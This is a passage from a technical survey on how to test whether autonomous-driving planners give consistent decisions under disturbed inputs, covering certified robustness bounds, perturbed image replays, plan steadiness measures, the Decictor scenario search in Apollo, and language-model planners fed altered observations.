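Because the averages come from samples, each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. *CROP* set this chance at 5% per state, and gives the confidence for N disturbed states as 0.95 to the power N. If the disturbance affects all 30 steps of a run, the guaranteed confidence that every certificate holds is about 21%. Cutting the chance of error to 0.05/30 per state raises this to about 95% and requires only a slightly larger advantage for the leading action. With 10,000 samples, the advantage needed to receive any certificate rises from about 2.4% of the value range to about 3.6%.

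In Pong, the certified radius was smallest when the choice of action mattered least. It was low while the ball flew towards the opponent and rose quickly as the ball came back, when every move affected whether the paddle would meet it. If driving planners behave the same way, the weakest certificates may be on an empty road, where "faster" and "keep speed" are worth nearly the same. Strict agreement would often fail there over changes that do little harm. Certificates could also be weak at a yellow light, where the choice matters more but stopping and continuing may both be reasonable.

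### Unchanged actions and guaranteed reward

*CROP* also certifies a minimum total reward, which allows actions to change as long as the total stays above that minimum. Two of its three reward certificates come from simulating many complete runs with noise. One gives a lower bound on the average reward but is too loose for practical use. The other gives a much tighter lower bound on a percentile of the reward, such as the median. Neither holds against an adversary who adapts to the noise during the run.

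The third certificate uses a search, which a tester can run even when some steps lack an action certificate. If the disturbance is smaller than every radius in the run, only one sequence of actions is possible. If it exceeds the radius at some step, the second-best action also becomes possible there, and the search follows both branches in the simulator until it has found every run the disturbance could cause. The lowest total reward among those runs is the guaranteed minimum. The amount of computation can grow very fast. If all five actions were possible at each of ten steps, there would be almost 9.8 million sequences. Some of the searches took four to five days.

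*CROP* applied all three certificates, along with the one for unchanged actions, to a simulated highway. At each step the planner received the positions and speeds of its own vehicle and the nearest others, then chose to change lane left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. It earned reward for driving fast, staying in the rightmost lane and not crashing. The experiment compared nine ways of training or running the planner. Runs lasted up to 30 steps, or 10 for the search.

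At low levels of smoothing noise, CARRL had the most consistent actions and the highest guaranteed reward. At higher levels, SA-MDP (PGD) had the most consistent actions but RadialRL had the highest guaranteed reward, so the planner whose actions are hardest to change does not necessarily have the best guaranteed result. This difference fits how the two methods train their networks. SA-MDP penalises a network whose preferred action changes under a small disturbance, while RadialRL minimises the worst loss a disturbance could cause. The evidence is limited, because the action certificates came from ten episodes in a simple simulator, and because RadialRL and CARRL showed a considerable gap between guaranteed reward and reward under actual attacks when the noise was high. Either the attacks were weak or the guarantees were loose, so a tighter method might rank the planners differently.

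Several later methods guarantee a minimum reward rather than an unchanged action. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) review them in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues certified reward against adaptive adversaries by limiting the total disturbance over the entire run, whereas *CROP* limits each step separately. ReCePS, from 2024, extended reward certificates to other measures of disturbance size. Li and colleagues add a certificate that penalises variable rewards as well as low ones. They found that training a planner to avoid risk generally raised its guaranteed reward, especially under large disturbances, but that too much risk aversion lowered it again. CARRL had shown the same weakness at large ε.

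### Bounding the steering around a lap

Methods for calculating a network's possible outputs have also improved. In September 2026, *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher) applied one of them, CROWN, to steering along entire routes. CROWN tracks a whole set of inputs through the network at once. Most of the network consists of simple sums, which are easy to track. The units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero are harder, so CROWN encloses the output of each one between two straight lines.

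If a unit's input can be anywhere between −1 and 3, the upper line runs from 0 at the left end to 3 at the right. At an input of 0, it allows an output as high as 0.75, although the true output is 0. These errors add up across thousands of units. Splitting the input range at zero removes the error for this unit, because its output is 0 on one side and equals its input on the other. Narrower ranges generally give tighter limits.

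Ghalan and colleagues trained four networks to steer a car in the CARLA driving simulator, two for a highway and two for an urban arterial road. The networks took images from a front camera and controlled only the steering, while the speed stayed at 32 km/h. For each road, one network learned only from clear conditions and the other from clear weather, fog, night and low sun.

At each chosen position, or *pose*, the simulator rendered a clear image and a disturbed one from exactly the same viewpoint. The set of disturbances consisted of every blend of the two,

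x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_disturbed − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

CROWN then had only one unknown, the strength s. Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 pieces, bounded the steering for each, and kept the worst result. With only four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the tolerance.

They used the network's output on the clear image as the reference and measured how far the steering could move from it, as a tester does when comparing two runs. They derived the tolerance from the room in the lane, where a centred car had 0.668 m to spare on each side. They estimated that a steering error lasts 1.85 seconds before the vehicle either corrects it or leaves the lane. An error of 0.84 degrees held for that long uses up the 0.668 m.

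The comparison averaged the deviations over all poses, counting left and right with opposite signs, instead of applying this tolerance to each pose. It certified the network if no choice of strengths could push the average beyond 0.84 degrees. Ghalan and colleagues had first tried judging each network by its worst image, but this rejected networks that drove without trouble. This is evidence against requiring steering to agree closely at every instant, at least with these networks.

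| Road | Network trained on | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Kept lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway | All four conditions | Kept lane, certified | Kept lane, certified | Kept lane, certified |
| Arterial | Clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial | All four conditions | Kept lane, not certified | Kept lane, not certified | Kept lane, certified |

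The certificate matched the simulated drives in ten of the twelve cases, not counting four in clear conditions, where the comparison is between an image and itself. In the two mismatches, the car stayed in its lane without a certificate. Ghalan and colleagues found actual combinations of strengths that took the average to about 1.2 times the tolerance in these cases, so the bound was not simply too loose. Those combinations vary from pose to pose, whereas each simulated drive used the same fog or darkness throughout.

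However, averaging over a lap can hide a dangerous error. The arterial lap had 133 poses. If the network steered 3 degrees wrong at two neighbouring poses and matched its clear-weather steering at the other 131, the average error would be about 0.05 degrees, far below the tolerance. By the study's formula, a 3-degree error held for 1.85 seconds would carry the car 2.4 m sideways.

The arterial results suggest that something like this happened. For the network trained only on clear images, the average deviation in full-strength fog was 0.69 times the tolerance, yet the car left its lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues note that the average reached 1.01 times the tolerance in a blend at 41% strength, and conclude that testing only the full condition would have missed the failure. But the failed laps took place in full-strength fog, so a worse result at 41% does not explain them. Local errors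 that cancelled in the average are a more likely cause. The low-sun case is similar, with an average of 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at 60%.

A network also might not react to a blend of two images as it would to thinner fog. Ghalan and colleagues abandoned a physical formula for fog because the network reacted much more strongly to it than to the simulator's fog, even though the images looked similar. They have not yet run driving tests at the intermediate fog strengths, and they call the evidence for failures at those strengths preliminary.

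### What remains unproved between poses

The network chose a steering angle five times a second, but the study computed a bound only for every eighth choice, so the poses it checked were 1.6 seconds, or about 14 m, apart. The certificate covers every blend at each of those poses. It does not cover the seven images in between, where a bend may begin or a lane marking may fade. The results for the arterial road also exclude its two intersections, where a conventional controller took over.

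Ghalan and colleagues could close part of this gap with more computing time. Each case took a few minutes, so computing a bound at every control step would probably take less than an hour. Those bounds would cover every image the network acts on in the clear run, but they wouldn't cover the perturbed run, because any change in steering moves the car off the original path. If the car is 20 cm to the left, the camera records a different image, and the certificate at the original pose does not apply to it.

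A proof about the perturbed run would have to cover images from nearby positions and headings as well as different strengths of fog. A linear blend between two images works for fog but not for movement. When a car moves sideways, a lane marking shifts across the image, but a blend shows two faint markings, one at the old position and one at the new. Ghalan and colleagues mention earlier work that divides the space around a system into regions where the image changes linearly with position. A camera on a real road would probably need a very large number of regions, and the displacement would still grow from one step to the next.

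## Recorded drives replayed with disturbed inputs

Replaying a recorded drive proves nothing about disturbances the tester did not try, but it works with real camera images and networks of any size. The recording fixes the camera's position, so replay leaves out the displacement that would occur on a road and that makes proofs so difficult.

### Steering angles on altered images

Early tests of this kind compared steering angles one image at a time. For *DeepTest*, Tian and colleagues tested three steering networks that had done well in a competition held by the online school Udacity. They altered the camera images in nine ways, including changing the brightness, blurring or rotating the image, and adding simulated fog or rain.

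Strict equality would cause false alarms, so they compared each new angle with a human-labelled one. The test therefore measures distance from the label, and it can accept a large disagreement between the original and altered runs. For example, if the label is 0 degrees and the network steers 4 degrees left on the original image and 4 degrees right on the altered one, the outputs are 8 degrees apart but equally far from the label.

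The relaxed rule still produced thousands of violations. The images that violated it had a mean squared error of 0.41 against the labels, compared with 0.035 for the originals. If these figures use the networks' own scale, where 1 means 25 degrees, the typical errors were about 16 and 5 degrees. The rule selects images with large errors, so a gap was bound to appear, but Tian and colleagues take it as a sign that the violations are likely to be real faults.

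The test also left out any alteration that raised the average error too much, because some alterations, such as rotating an image by 30 degrees, may change the right answer. This filter would also discard a fog effect that misled the network on most images, so the test may miss the most harmful disturbances.

*DeepRoad* simulated more realistic weather. Zhang and colleagues trained an image-generating network on 1,000 video frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain, then used it to redraw recorded highway drives. They counted the images on which the steering angle changed by more than a set amount.

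| Weather | Network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The two drives contain 20,826 images in total, so Autumn's angle changed by more than 10 degrees on at least a quarter of them in rain and more than half in snow. Rwightman's angle changed that much far less often, although Rwightman had ranked below the other two in the competition.

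Autumn's count in rain is the same at every bound, so every change above 10 degrees was also above 40. According to *DeepTest*, steering angles in the Udacity data reach only 25 degrees to either side, and most should be close to zero on a highway. A change of more than 40 degrees would usually put the output outside the car's steering range. Either the network failed completely in rain, or the figures are on another scale, such as the angle of the steering wheel.

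The scale also determines how strict the bounds are. If the angles are measured at the front wheels, a change of 10 degrees takes the car from driving straight to turning on a circle of about 16 m radius, so even the tightest bound would be far too loose. If they are measured at the steering wheel, the same change turns the front wheels by less than 1 degree, given a typical steering ratio of 15 to 1.

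Autumn steers by optical flow, the apparent movement between successive images. The generator redrew each image separately, so snow texture that changes from one image to the next could look like movement. This could explain why Autumn does worst. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that Autumn makes no use of earlier images, but optical flow depends on them. They also judged the generated images by eye, so some steering changes may be correct responses to a road edge that the generator had shifted.

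### A large driving model in noise, darkness and fog

Newer planners produce a whole path, and some also give a reason for it. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model with 10 billion parameters. It takes images from several cameras and the vehicle's recent movement, and produces a path of 64 points for the next 6.4 seconds. It also writes a short reason, for example that the vehicle is slowing because the car ahead is braking.

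The test used 1,996 recorded scenarios and eight disturbances: four levels of random pixel noise, images at 40% and 160% of normal brightness, light fog (about 500 m visibility), and heavy fog (about 100 m). Including the undisturbed runs, there were about 18,000 trials. In each disturbed run, every camera received the same kind of disturbance. The model generates words partly at random, so each disturbed run used the same random seed as the undisturbed run it was paired with.

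The experiment used only one planning moment from each scenario, so it measures agreement at a single time step in many scenarios, not throughout a drive. A full replay would have been slow, because each plan took 8 to 15 seconds to compute on one graphics processor. At 8 seconds per plan and ten plans per second of driving, replaying 20 seconds of every scenario under all nine conditions would take that processor about 11 months.

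| Condition | Average error (m) | Stated reason changed | Path moved by more than 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 2.00 | – | – |
| Noise, level 10 | 2.01 | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Bright | 2.06 | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Dark | 2.06 | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Noise, level 30 | 2.07 | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise, level 50 | 2.16 | 45.4% | 61.0% |
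| Noise, level 70 | 2.30 | 52.7% | 70.6% |

The average error is the mean distance between the planned path and the recorded one. Darkness raised it by only 5 cm, which is not statistically significant, yet more than half of the planned paths moved past the 5 m threshold. A test of accuracy alone would have missed most of this disagreement, because a path can shift from 2 m on one side of the recorded path to 2 m on the other without changing its error.

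However, the 5 m threshold is smaller than it sounds. Priyadershi and Frtunikj compare two paths by squaring the distance between them at each of the 64 points, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A total of 5 m is therefore a gap of about 0.63 m if the gap is the same at every point. If the gap grows steadily from zero, it reaches about 1.1 m at the end of the path. Neither figure supports their claim that 5 m is enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed. The gap may also be along the road rather than sideways, for example if the car brakes slightly later.

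The reported errors confirm that these totals are not average gaps. Each path lies about 2 m from the recorded one on average, so two paths can be at most about 4 m apart on average, yet the mean deviation over all pairs is about 10 m. When the gap grows steadily, the second half of the path also accounts for 87% of the sum of squares, and a vehicle would normally replan before driving that half.

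Even so, the mildest noise moved 18.8% of the paths past the threshold. If a drive had to stay within this threshold at every step, at most about 81% of whole drives could pass, because the rest already failed at the one step tested.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj fit a straight line to the noise results and find that the average error rises by about 0.05 m for every 10 units of noise. They acknowledge that four noise levels are few for fitting a line. The increases between successive levels were 0.06, 0.09 and 0.14 m, so the line may underestimate the effect of noise heavier than they tested. The error rose most in scenarios where mistakes are dangerous. It increased by up to 0.36 m at stop signals and 0.34 m when following another vehicle, although vehicle-following had the lowest error in undisturbed runs.

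Filtering the images before they reached the model helped little. Six standard filters reduced the average deviation of about 22 m by 0.3 to 0.7 m, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. The filters lowered the deviation by 9.8 m where it had been above 30 m and raised it by 7.9 m where it had been below 10 m. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a vehicle should filter only badly degraded images. But the same pattern would appear if filtering changed the path at random, since extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

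### When the stated reason changes too

The paths moved much further when the model also changed its stated reason. The mean deviation was 4.1 m in the 10,525 pairs with identically worded reasons and 21.8 m in the 5,443 pairs with differently worded ones. If spread evenly over the 64 points, these deviations correspond to gaps of about 0.5 m and 2.7 m at each point.

Across the eight disturbances, the share of changed reasons and the average deviation correlated at 0.99. That figure compares only eight averages, and a stronger disturbance is likely to raise both measures. For individual pairs the correlation was 0.53, so changed wording accounts for about 28% of the variation in how far the path moved. Used as a warning of a deviation above 5 m, changed wording caught 65% of such deviations and gave a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. Under the heaviest noise, the false-alarm rate rose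 to 27%.

A reason counted as changed if even one word differed. In one example, the reason went from keeping distance from the car ahead to keeping the lane because nothing needed attention, which is clearly a different decision. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that 98.9% of the changed reasons differed in an action word or in an object they mentioned. Some of these differences might still be harmless, such as "car" becoming "vehicle".

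Some randomness remains even when runs use the same random seed. A slight disturbance can change one randomly sampled word, and the rest of the text may then change too. Comparing undisturbed runs with different seeds would show how much of the 18.1% at the lowest noise level comes from this.

It is also unclear whether the reason influences the path. The model's average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 m when its text was limited to a single token (a word or part of a word), too short to state a reason. But this limit also removed computation that might have helped. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational, since whatever the model extracts from the images may affect the reason and the path separately.

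### Answers that change with the order of the options

Vision-language models (VLMs) answer questions about images, so a tester can disturb the wording as well as the image. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the *flip rate* of a multiple-choice question as the probability that the model's preferred answer changes when the tester shuffles the options. One minus the flip rate is therefore an agreement rate across orderings of the options instead of time steps.

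Their published results give accuracy, not flip rates. They first scored the models on one answer to each question. They then asked each question several times with the options in different orders, and gave credit only if the model was right every time. The last column below gives the expected accuracy over four rounds for a model that either knows the answer or guesses at random among four options.

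| Model | Correct once | Correct every time | Expected from knowing or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1% | 69.1% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 66.1% | 68% |
| LLaVA-Video | 65.4% | 58.1% | 54% |
| CogVLM-17B | 53.1% | 29.3% | 38% |

Guessing could explain most of the drop for Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o. CogVLM did clearly worse than guessing alone would explain, so the order of the options probably affected its answers. Chang and colleagues attribute the drops to sensitivity to option order in one passage and largely to guessing in another. The difference matters when comparing two runs, because a model that guesses can give different answers even when the input is the same.

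Chang and colleagues also say that rewording a question should not change the answer, but they report results only for reordering the options. Their questions are about the scene, such as the colour of a car or the speed limit, so a different answer does not necessarily mean a different driving action.

### Steering differences that build up on the road

As noted earlier, a constant steering difference of 0.5 degrees can count as agreement at every step and still move the car sideways. If a car with a wheelbase L of 2.8 m drove at a speed v of 15 m/s (54 km/h) with this steering error δ for a time t of 4 seconds, it would move sideways by about

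y = v² × tan δ × t² / (2L) = 15² × 0.00873 × 4² / 5.6 ≈ 5.6 m.

This calculation assumes that the original run is straight, the speed is constant and the tyres do not slip sideways. It also assumes that the steering error keeps the same size and direction and that nothing corrects it. The 0.5 degrees is measured at the front wheels. If it were measured at the steering wheel, with a steering ratio of 15 to 1, the car would move only about 0.37 m sideways.

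A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. The error at the front wheels would use that up in about 1.6 seconds. The tolerance would have to be about 0.08 degrees to keep the car in its lane for all 4 seconds without correction.

The direction of the steering error matters as much as its size. If the 0.5-degree difference switched between left and right every tenth of a second, the agreement rate would be the same, but the car would end up only about 14 cm to the side. A tester should therefore record which way the steering differs and add up the effect with a simple vehicle model. This calculation still leaves out the planner's own corrections, which only a closed-loop test can include.

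### Plan steadiness within one run

Researchers often call plan steadiness "temporal consistency". It is easy to confuse with agreement between two runs, because both measures compare plans and give a distance in metres.

*From Prediction to Planning With Goal Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals* calls its measure of steadiness *temporal plan instability* and defines it as

‖p_T(τ) − p_{T−1}(τ+1)‖,

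where p_k(τ) is the k-th point of the plan made at step τ, and T is the last point. The next plan starts one step later, so its second-to-last point refers to the same moment as the last point of the old plan. The paper reports the measure for six planners on intersection scenarios from nuPlan, a large set of recorded drives, together with their driving results.

| Planner | Instability (m) | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Runs without an at-fault collision |
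|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM/MOBIL (fixed rules) | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 90% |
| Urban Driver | 1.51 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 85% |
| Urban Driver, medium | 1.78 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 84% |
| Urban Driver, small | 1.84 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 79% |
| GC-PGP | 2.80 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 88% |
| PGP | 3.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 89% |

Steadier planners generally had better closed-loop scores. The open-loop score, which rewards staying close to the human driver's path, ranked the best closed-loop planner last. However, steadier planners were not generally better at avoiding collisions. PGP was the least steady planner but had the second-best collision record, perhaps partly because it moved slowly, covering only 36% of the human driver's distance. The link between steadiness and closed-loop scores is weak evidence that steadiness itself improves driving, because there were only six planners and three were versions of the same network.

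PGP's decisions can change between time steps because it was designed to predict what other vehicles might do, so its predictions cover several routes and it can switch between them. GC-PGP restricts the same network to the planned route. This removes most of the switching between turning and going straight, but the planner can still switch between speeds.

Song, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Shake the Wheel*, measure *trajectory prediction consistency* by comparing two successive plans over the whole stretch of road they share, not just at one point near the end. A lower value again means a steadier plan. As printed, the formula divides a single square root by the number of paths in the dataset, so the result would shrink as the dataset grew. The reported values, in metres, are presumably averages of a separate root for each path.

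The MomAD planner generates several candidate paths and finds the one closest to its previous plan. It measures closeness by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. It then refines the plan using stored information from the previous step. On the nuScenes dataset of recorded drives, the consistency values were 0.30, 0.53 and 0.78 m for plans reaching 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead. The instability figures above come from different drives and longer plans, so they are not comparable with these values.

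Most of the nuScenes drives are straight, so Song and colleagues also tested MomAD on a set of turns. For plans reaching 6 seconds ahead, it improved consistency by 0.97 m, or 33%, over an earlier planner, SparseDrive, which implies that inconsistency fell from about 2.9 to 1.9 m. The collision rate also fell by 26%, though the set contains only 17 scenes. MomAD was trained with noise in what it perceived, so the steadier plans may not be the only reason for the improvement.

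Both measures treat a large change in the path as worse than a small one, even if the small one reverses a decision. A patent application, *Decision Consistency Profiler for an Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2023), describes a program that checks for changes in the decision itself. A simulator replays a recorded drive, and the planner produces a new plan every tenth of a second. The program compares each plan's shape and speeds with those of earlier plans and deducts points if they represent different decisions. For example, a planner loses points if its plan passes a blocking vehicle on the left in one frame and on the right in the next.

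The example program keeps two minutes of plans, 1,200 in total, and compares each new plan with all of them. At 50 km/h, the oldest plan was made about 1.7 km back, where a different decision may well have been right. Keeping only a few seconds of plans would avoid most penalties for such differences. Comparing each plan instead with the one from the same step of an undisturbed run would measure agreement between runs.

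Suppose two planners each approach a blocking vehicle, and their plans to pass on the left (L) and on the right (R) end 3 m apart.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A, original run | L | R | L | R | L | R |
| Planner A, perturbed run | L | R | L | R | L | R |
| Planner B, original run | L | L | L | L | L | L |
| Planner B, perturbed run | R | R | R | R | R | R |

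Planner A meets strict agreement, although its plan jumps by 3 m at every step and the car may never get around the obstacle. Planner B is perfectly steady in both runs but has an agreement rate of zero. Passing on either side may be safe, or the disturbance may have hidden a cyclist on the right, and neither measure distinguishes these cases.

Two steady runs can also drift apart gradually. Suppose both start by planning the same position a few seconds ahead. If one run shifts that position 0.2 m to the left at each step and the other shifts it 0.2 m to the right, the planned positions are 4 m apart after ten steps.

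Methods that make a planner steadier can either reduce or prolong the effect of a disturbance. If glare affects one image in the middle of a drive, a planner that favours its previous plan may stay on the left despite it. But if the glare comes just as the planner first chooses a side, the planner may choose the right and stay there after the glare has gone, in which case one disturbed image causes a disagreement at every later step.

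## Simulated drives compared from start to finish

In a closed-loop simulator, a tester can compare two complete drives, including whatever follows from a changed decision. The most direct test of this kind is *Decictor*, which Cheng and colleagues built to check whether a planner keeps to the best path when something irrelevant changes around it. In one of their examples, two small obstacles stand on the lane boundaries. The vehicle could pass them on its original path with more than half a metre to spare, but the planner chooses a worse path.

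The definition starts from a scenario s in which the vehicle drives an optimal path τ(s). The planner's path decision is robust at s if

for every s′: ‖s − s′‖_δ = True ⟹ ε(τ(s), τ(s′)) = True.

The first condition has only two values, although it looks like a distance. It holds if s′ differs from s only in the other road users and obstacles and the original path is still optimal. The second condition, ε, holds if the vehicle drives equivalent paths in the two scenarios. In a deterministic simulator, strict agreement would guarantee equivalent paths, because the same actions from the same starting point produce the same path. Equivalent paths do not guarantee strict agreement, because a vehicle can follow one path with many different sequences of braking and accelerating.

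People choose the starting scenarios and confirm that the original path is optimal, so a matching path is better evidence of good driving than agreement between two unchecked runs.

### Changing the traffic without blocking the path

*Decictor* can add a vehicle or a traffic cone, remove one it added earlier, or replace one. It plans the route of an added vehicle two seconds at a time. It computes the area the vehicle could reach from its current position within its speed and steering limits. It then excludes the strip of road that the vehicle under test covered during those two seconds of the original run, and the strips other road users covered, and picks a random point in what remains. If nothing remains, it discards that vehicle.

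Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot guarantee an unaffected path. They checked by moving the vehicle along its original path in the changed scenarios, and it could complete the drive in 97.9% of them. The original path was still possible in those cases but not necessarily the best choice, since a careful driver might leave more room beside a lorry than the strip allows.

The simulator then runs the changed scenario with the planner in control. If the vehicle crashes or fails to complete its task, *Decictor* sets the run aside, because other tools already look for such failures. Otherwise, *Decictor* divides the map into squares of 2 m and lists the squares that the original and new paths each cross. The overlap is the number of squares on both paths divided by the number on at least one. An overlap above 0.6 counts as the same decision. For example, if the original path covers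 100 squares and the new one shares 80 of them and adds 20 others, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67, and the planner passes. With 70 shared and 30 new squares, the overlap is 70/130, or 0.54, and the planner fails.

Scenarios that pass can still be useful to the search. *Decictor* scores each one by the average distance between the new path and the original, plus a statistical measure of how much the vehicle's heading, speed and acceleration changed. It keeps the four best-scoring scenarios and modifies them next. A cone that makes the vehicle slow down slightly therefore stays in the scenario, and adding a second cone may make the vehicle move into another lane.

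### What the search found in Apollo

Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 in its built-in simulator. The simulator gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings, so poor camera images cannot explain the failures. The six starting scenarios included turns, a U-turn and an intersection. The team ran each four-hour search ten times. They compared *Decictor* with two random methods and seven tools designed to cause safety failures. The table gives average totals for the six scenarios.

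| Method | Worse paths found | Confirmed by all the authors | Changes that left the original path drivable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decictor* | 63.9 | 38.7 | 97.9% |
| Random choice among the same permitted changes | 35.4 | 20.9 | 97.1% |
| BehAVExplor, a safety-testing tool | 17.2 | 8.4 | 32.0% |
| Random changes without restrictions | 16.7 | 9.5 | 70.8% |

BehAVExplor found the largest number of worse paths among the seven safety tools, but none of the seven was designed for this task. The fairer comparison is with random choice among the same permitted changes, and *Decictor*'s guided search found 1.8 times as many cases as that. About 60% of the cases from each method were confirmed, so the guided search found more failures, but they were no clearer.

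The reviewers counted a case as confirmed only if all of them judged the new path worse. All 9.0 cases in the lane-following scenario met this standard, but only 1.1 of 5.8 did in another. An overlap below the threshold is therefore a reason to inspect a drive, but is often not enough to confirm that the new path is worse.

Each simulated scenario took about 78 seconds, so a four-hour search could try about 186. At that rate, *Decictor* flagged nearly 6% of the scenarios it tried. This figure would overstate how often Apollo makes such mistakes on the road, because the search builds on changes that have already disturbed the vehicle.

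Stationary obstacles caused about two thirds of the failures. In 29% of all failures the planner overestimated the effect of obstacles at the lane boundaries, in 28% it misjudged the space between parallel obstacles, and in 10% it gave too much weight to keeping its distance. In one case, two obstacles near a junction exit made the planner treat a 3.5 m wide lane as impassable for a 2.1 m wide vehicle. Other failures involved traffic. The planner once abandoned a lane change because it treated a slow vehicle ahead as stationary, although that vehicle had moved on by the time the planner's own vehicle arrived.

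To find out which parts of the method mattered, Cheng and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time.

| Version of *Decictor* | Worse paths found |
|---|---|
| Complete | 63.9 |
| No restriction on where new road users may go | 25.8 |
| Restriction applied at single instants, not over two seconds | 45.3 |
| Adds road users but never removes them | 41.2 |
| Chooses scenarios at random | 35.4 |
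| Chooses scenarios by overlap | 35.0 |
| Chooses scenarios by path distance only | 48.2 |
| Chooses scenarios by heading, speed and acceleration only | 48.6 |

Overlap guided the search no better than chance. A path can move within its squares without changing the overlap score, so the score often doesn't show that the path is close to changing. Heading, speed and acceleration were as useful for guiding the search as the distance between paths. This suggests that Apollo's behaviour over time often shifts before its path does, but the final verdict doesn't take that behaviour into account.

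### What a comparison of paths leaves out

A list of squares does not record times, so a vehicle that brakes late, brakes hard or waits ten seconds at an empty junction still passes if it completes the drive along the same path. Cheng and colleagues reasonably chose the measure because even human drivers weave slightly within a lane, and comparing exact positions would count that as a changed decision. But the measure also leaves out most of what strict agreement is meant to check.

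The threshold also allows large detours. If the perturbed run replaces k of the original n squares with k others, the overlap is (n − k)/(n + k), which exceeds 0.6 whenever k is less than a quarter of n. On a straight 200 m drive covering 100 squares, the vehicle could drive 48 m in the next lane and still pass. On a 2 km drive, it could drive almost 500 m there. Strict agreement is harder to achieve in longer scenarios, but a detour of fixed length lowers the overlap less.

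The overlap also depends on the position of the grid. If a road runs parallel to the grid and the path lies 5 cm from the edge of a row of squares, a 10 cm shift across that edge reduces the overlap to zero, while a 1.9 m shift within the row leaves it at 1. Roads at an angle to the grid cross its lines regularly, so they produce less extreme results. Human reviewers can reject false alarms caused by the grid, but they never see detours that aren't flagged.

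### Disagreement after the first divergence

Comparing actions at matching times would catch late braking, but it can make one late decision look like many errors. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) has to stop at a line 37.5 m ahead. In the original run, it brakes at once at 3 m/s² and stops after 5 seconds. In the perturbed run, it starts braking half a second late, with only 30 m left, so it brakes at 3.75 m/s² and stops 4.5 seconds from the start.

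At ten time steps a second, the planner makes a mistake for five steps, then correctly brakes harder for the next 40 because the vehicle is closer to the line. The vehicle is stationary for the last five steps. Different ways of comparing the two runs give very different results.

| What the tester compares | Result |
|---|---|
| Deceleration at the same time steps, with no tolerance | Disagreement at all 50 steps |
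| Actions up to the first divergence | Disagreement at step 1 |
| Speeds, with a time shift of up to half a second | Agreement |
| Paths | Agreement |
| Actions with and without the disturbance, from the same position | Disagreement at 5 steps |

Stopping at the first divergence has the clearest justification. If the simulator is deterministic and only the sensor readings differ, both runs are in the same state up to that point. But this method cannot distinguish braking half a second late from never braking, and it leaves the rest of the drive untested. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a changed decision, as assumed earlier, the first change comes at step 100 on average, ten seconds into the drive.

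Whole drives can be compared by allowing a time shift between them, an option that *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) again offers for speed records. In the braking example, the vehicle reaches every speed between 15 m/s and zero in both runs, at times no more than half a second apart. If the permitted shift can vary during the run, the two speed records match perfectly and the comparison misses the 25% harder braking. Aligning the decelerations would reveal it, because no time shift turns 3.75 m/s² into 3 m/s². The choice of quantity to compare therefore matters as much as the size of the permitted shift.

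Comparing paths removes the timing problem, but here it also hides the error, because the vehicle stays in its lane and stops at the same line. Paths are useful for testing which way the vehicle goes but of little use for testing when it brakes.

The last row of the table separates the first mistake from its consequences. At each step of the perturbed run, the tester also computes what the planner would do from the same position without the disturbance. From half a second onwards, the planner brakes at 3.75 m/s² either way, so only the first five steps count as errors. This method needs a second calculation at every step and, as in replay, a separate copy of any memory. The tester would still have to check how the drive ends, because the number of wrong steps does not measure the harm they did.

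### Language-model planners at a frozen time step

In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) used a similar comparison for general-purpose language models acting as planners. At each step on a simulated highway, the model reads a description of its own vehicle and the five nearest others, then chooses to accelerate, slow down, change lane left or right, or carry on.

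In the first experiment, which was open-loop, a conventional planner drove the vehicle while researchers asked four language models at each step what they would do. The researchers then altered the descriptions given to the models and asked again. They removed the positions, speeds, accelerations or lanes, added a little random noise to the numbers, or shuffled the order of the details. The *inconsistency rate* is the share of answers that changed.

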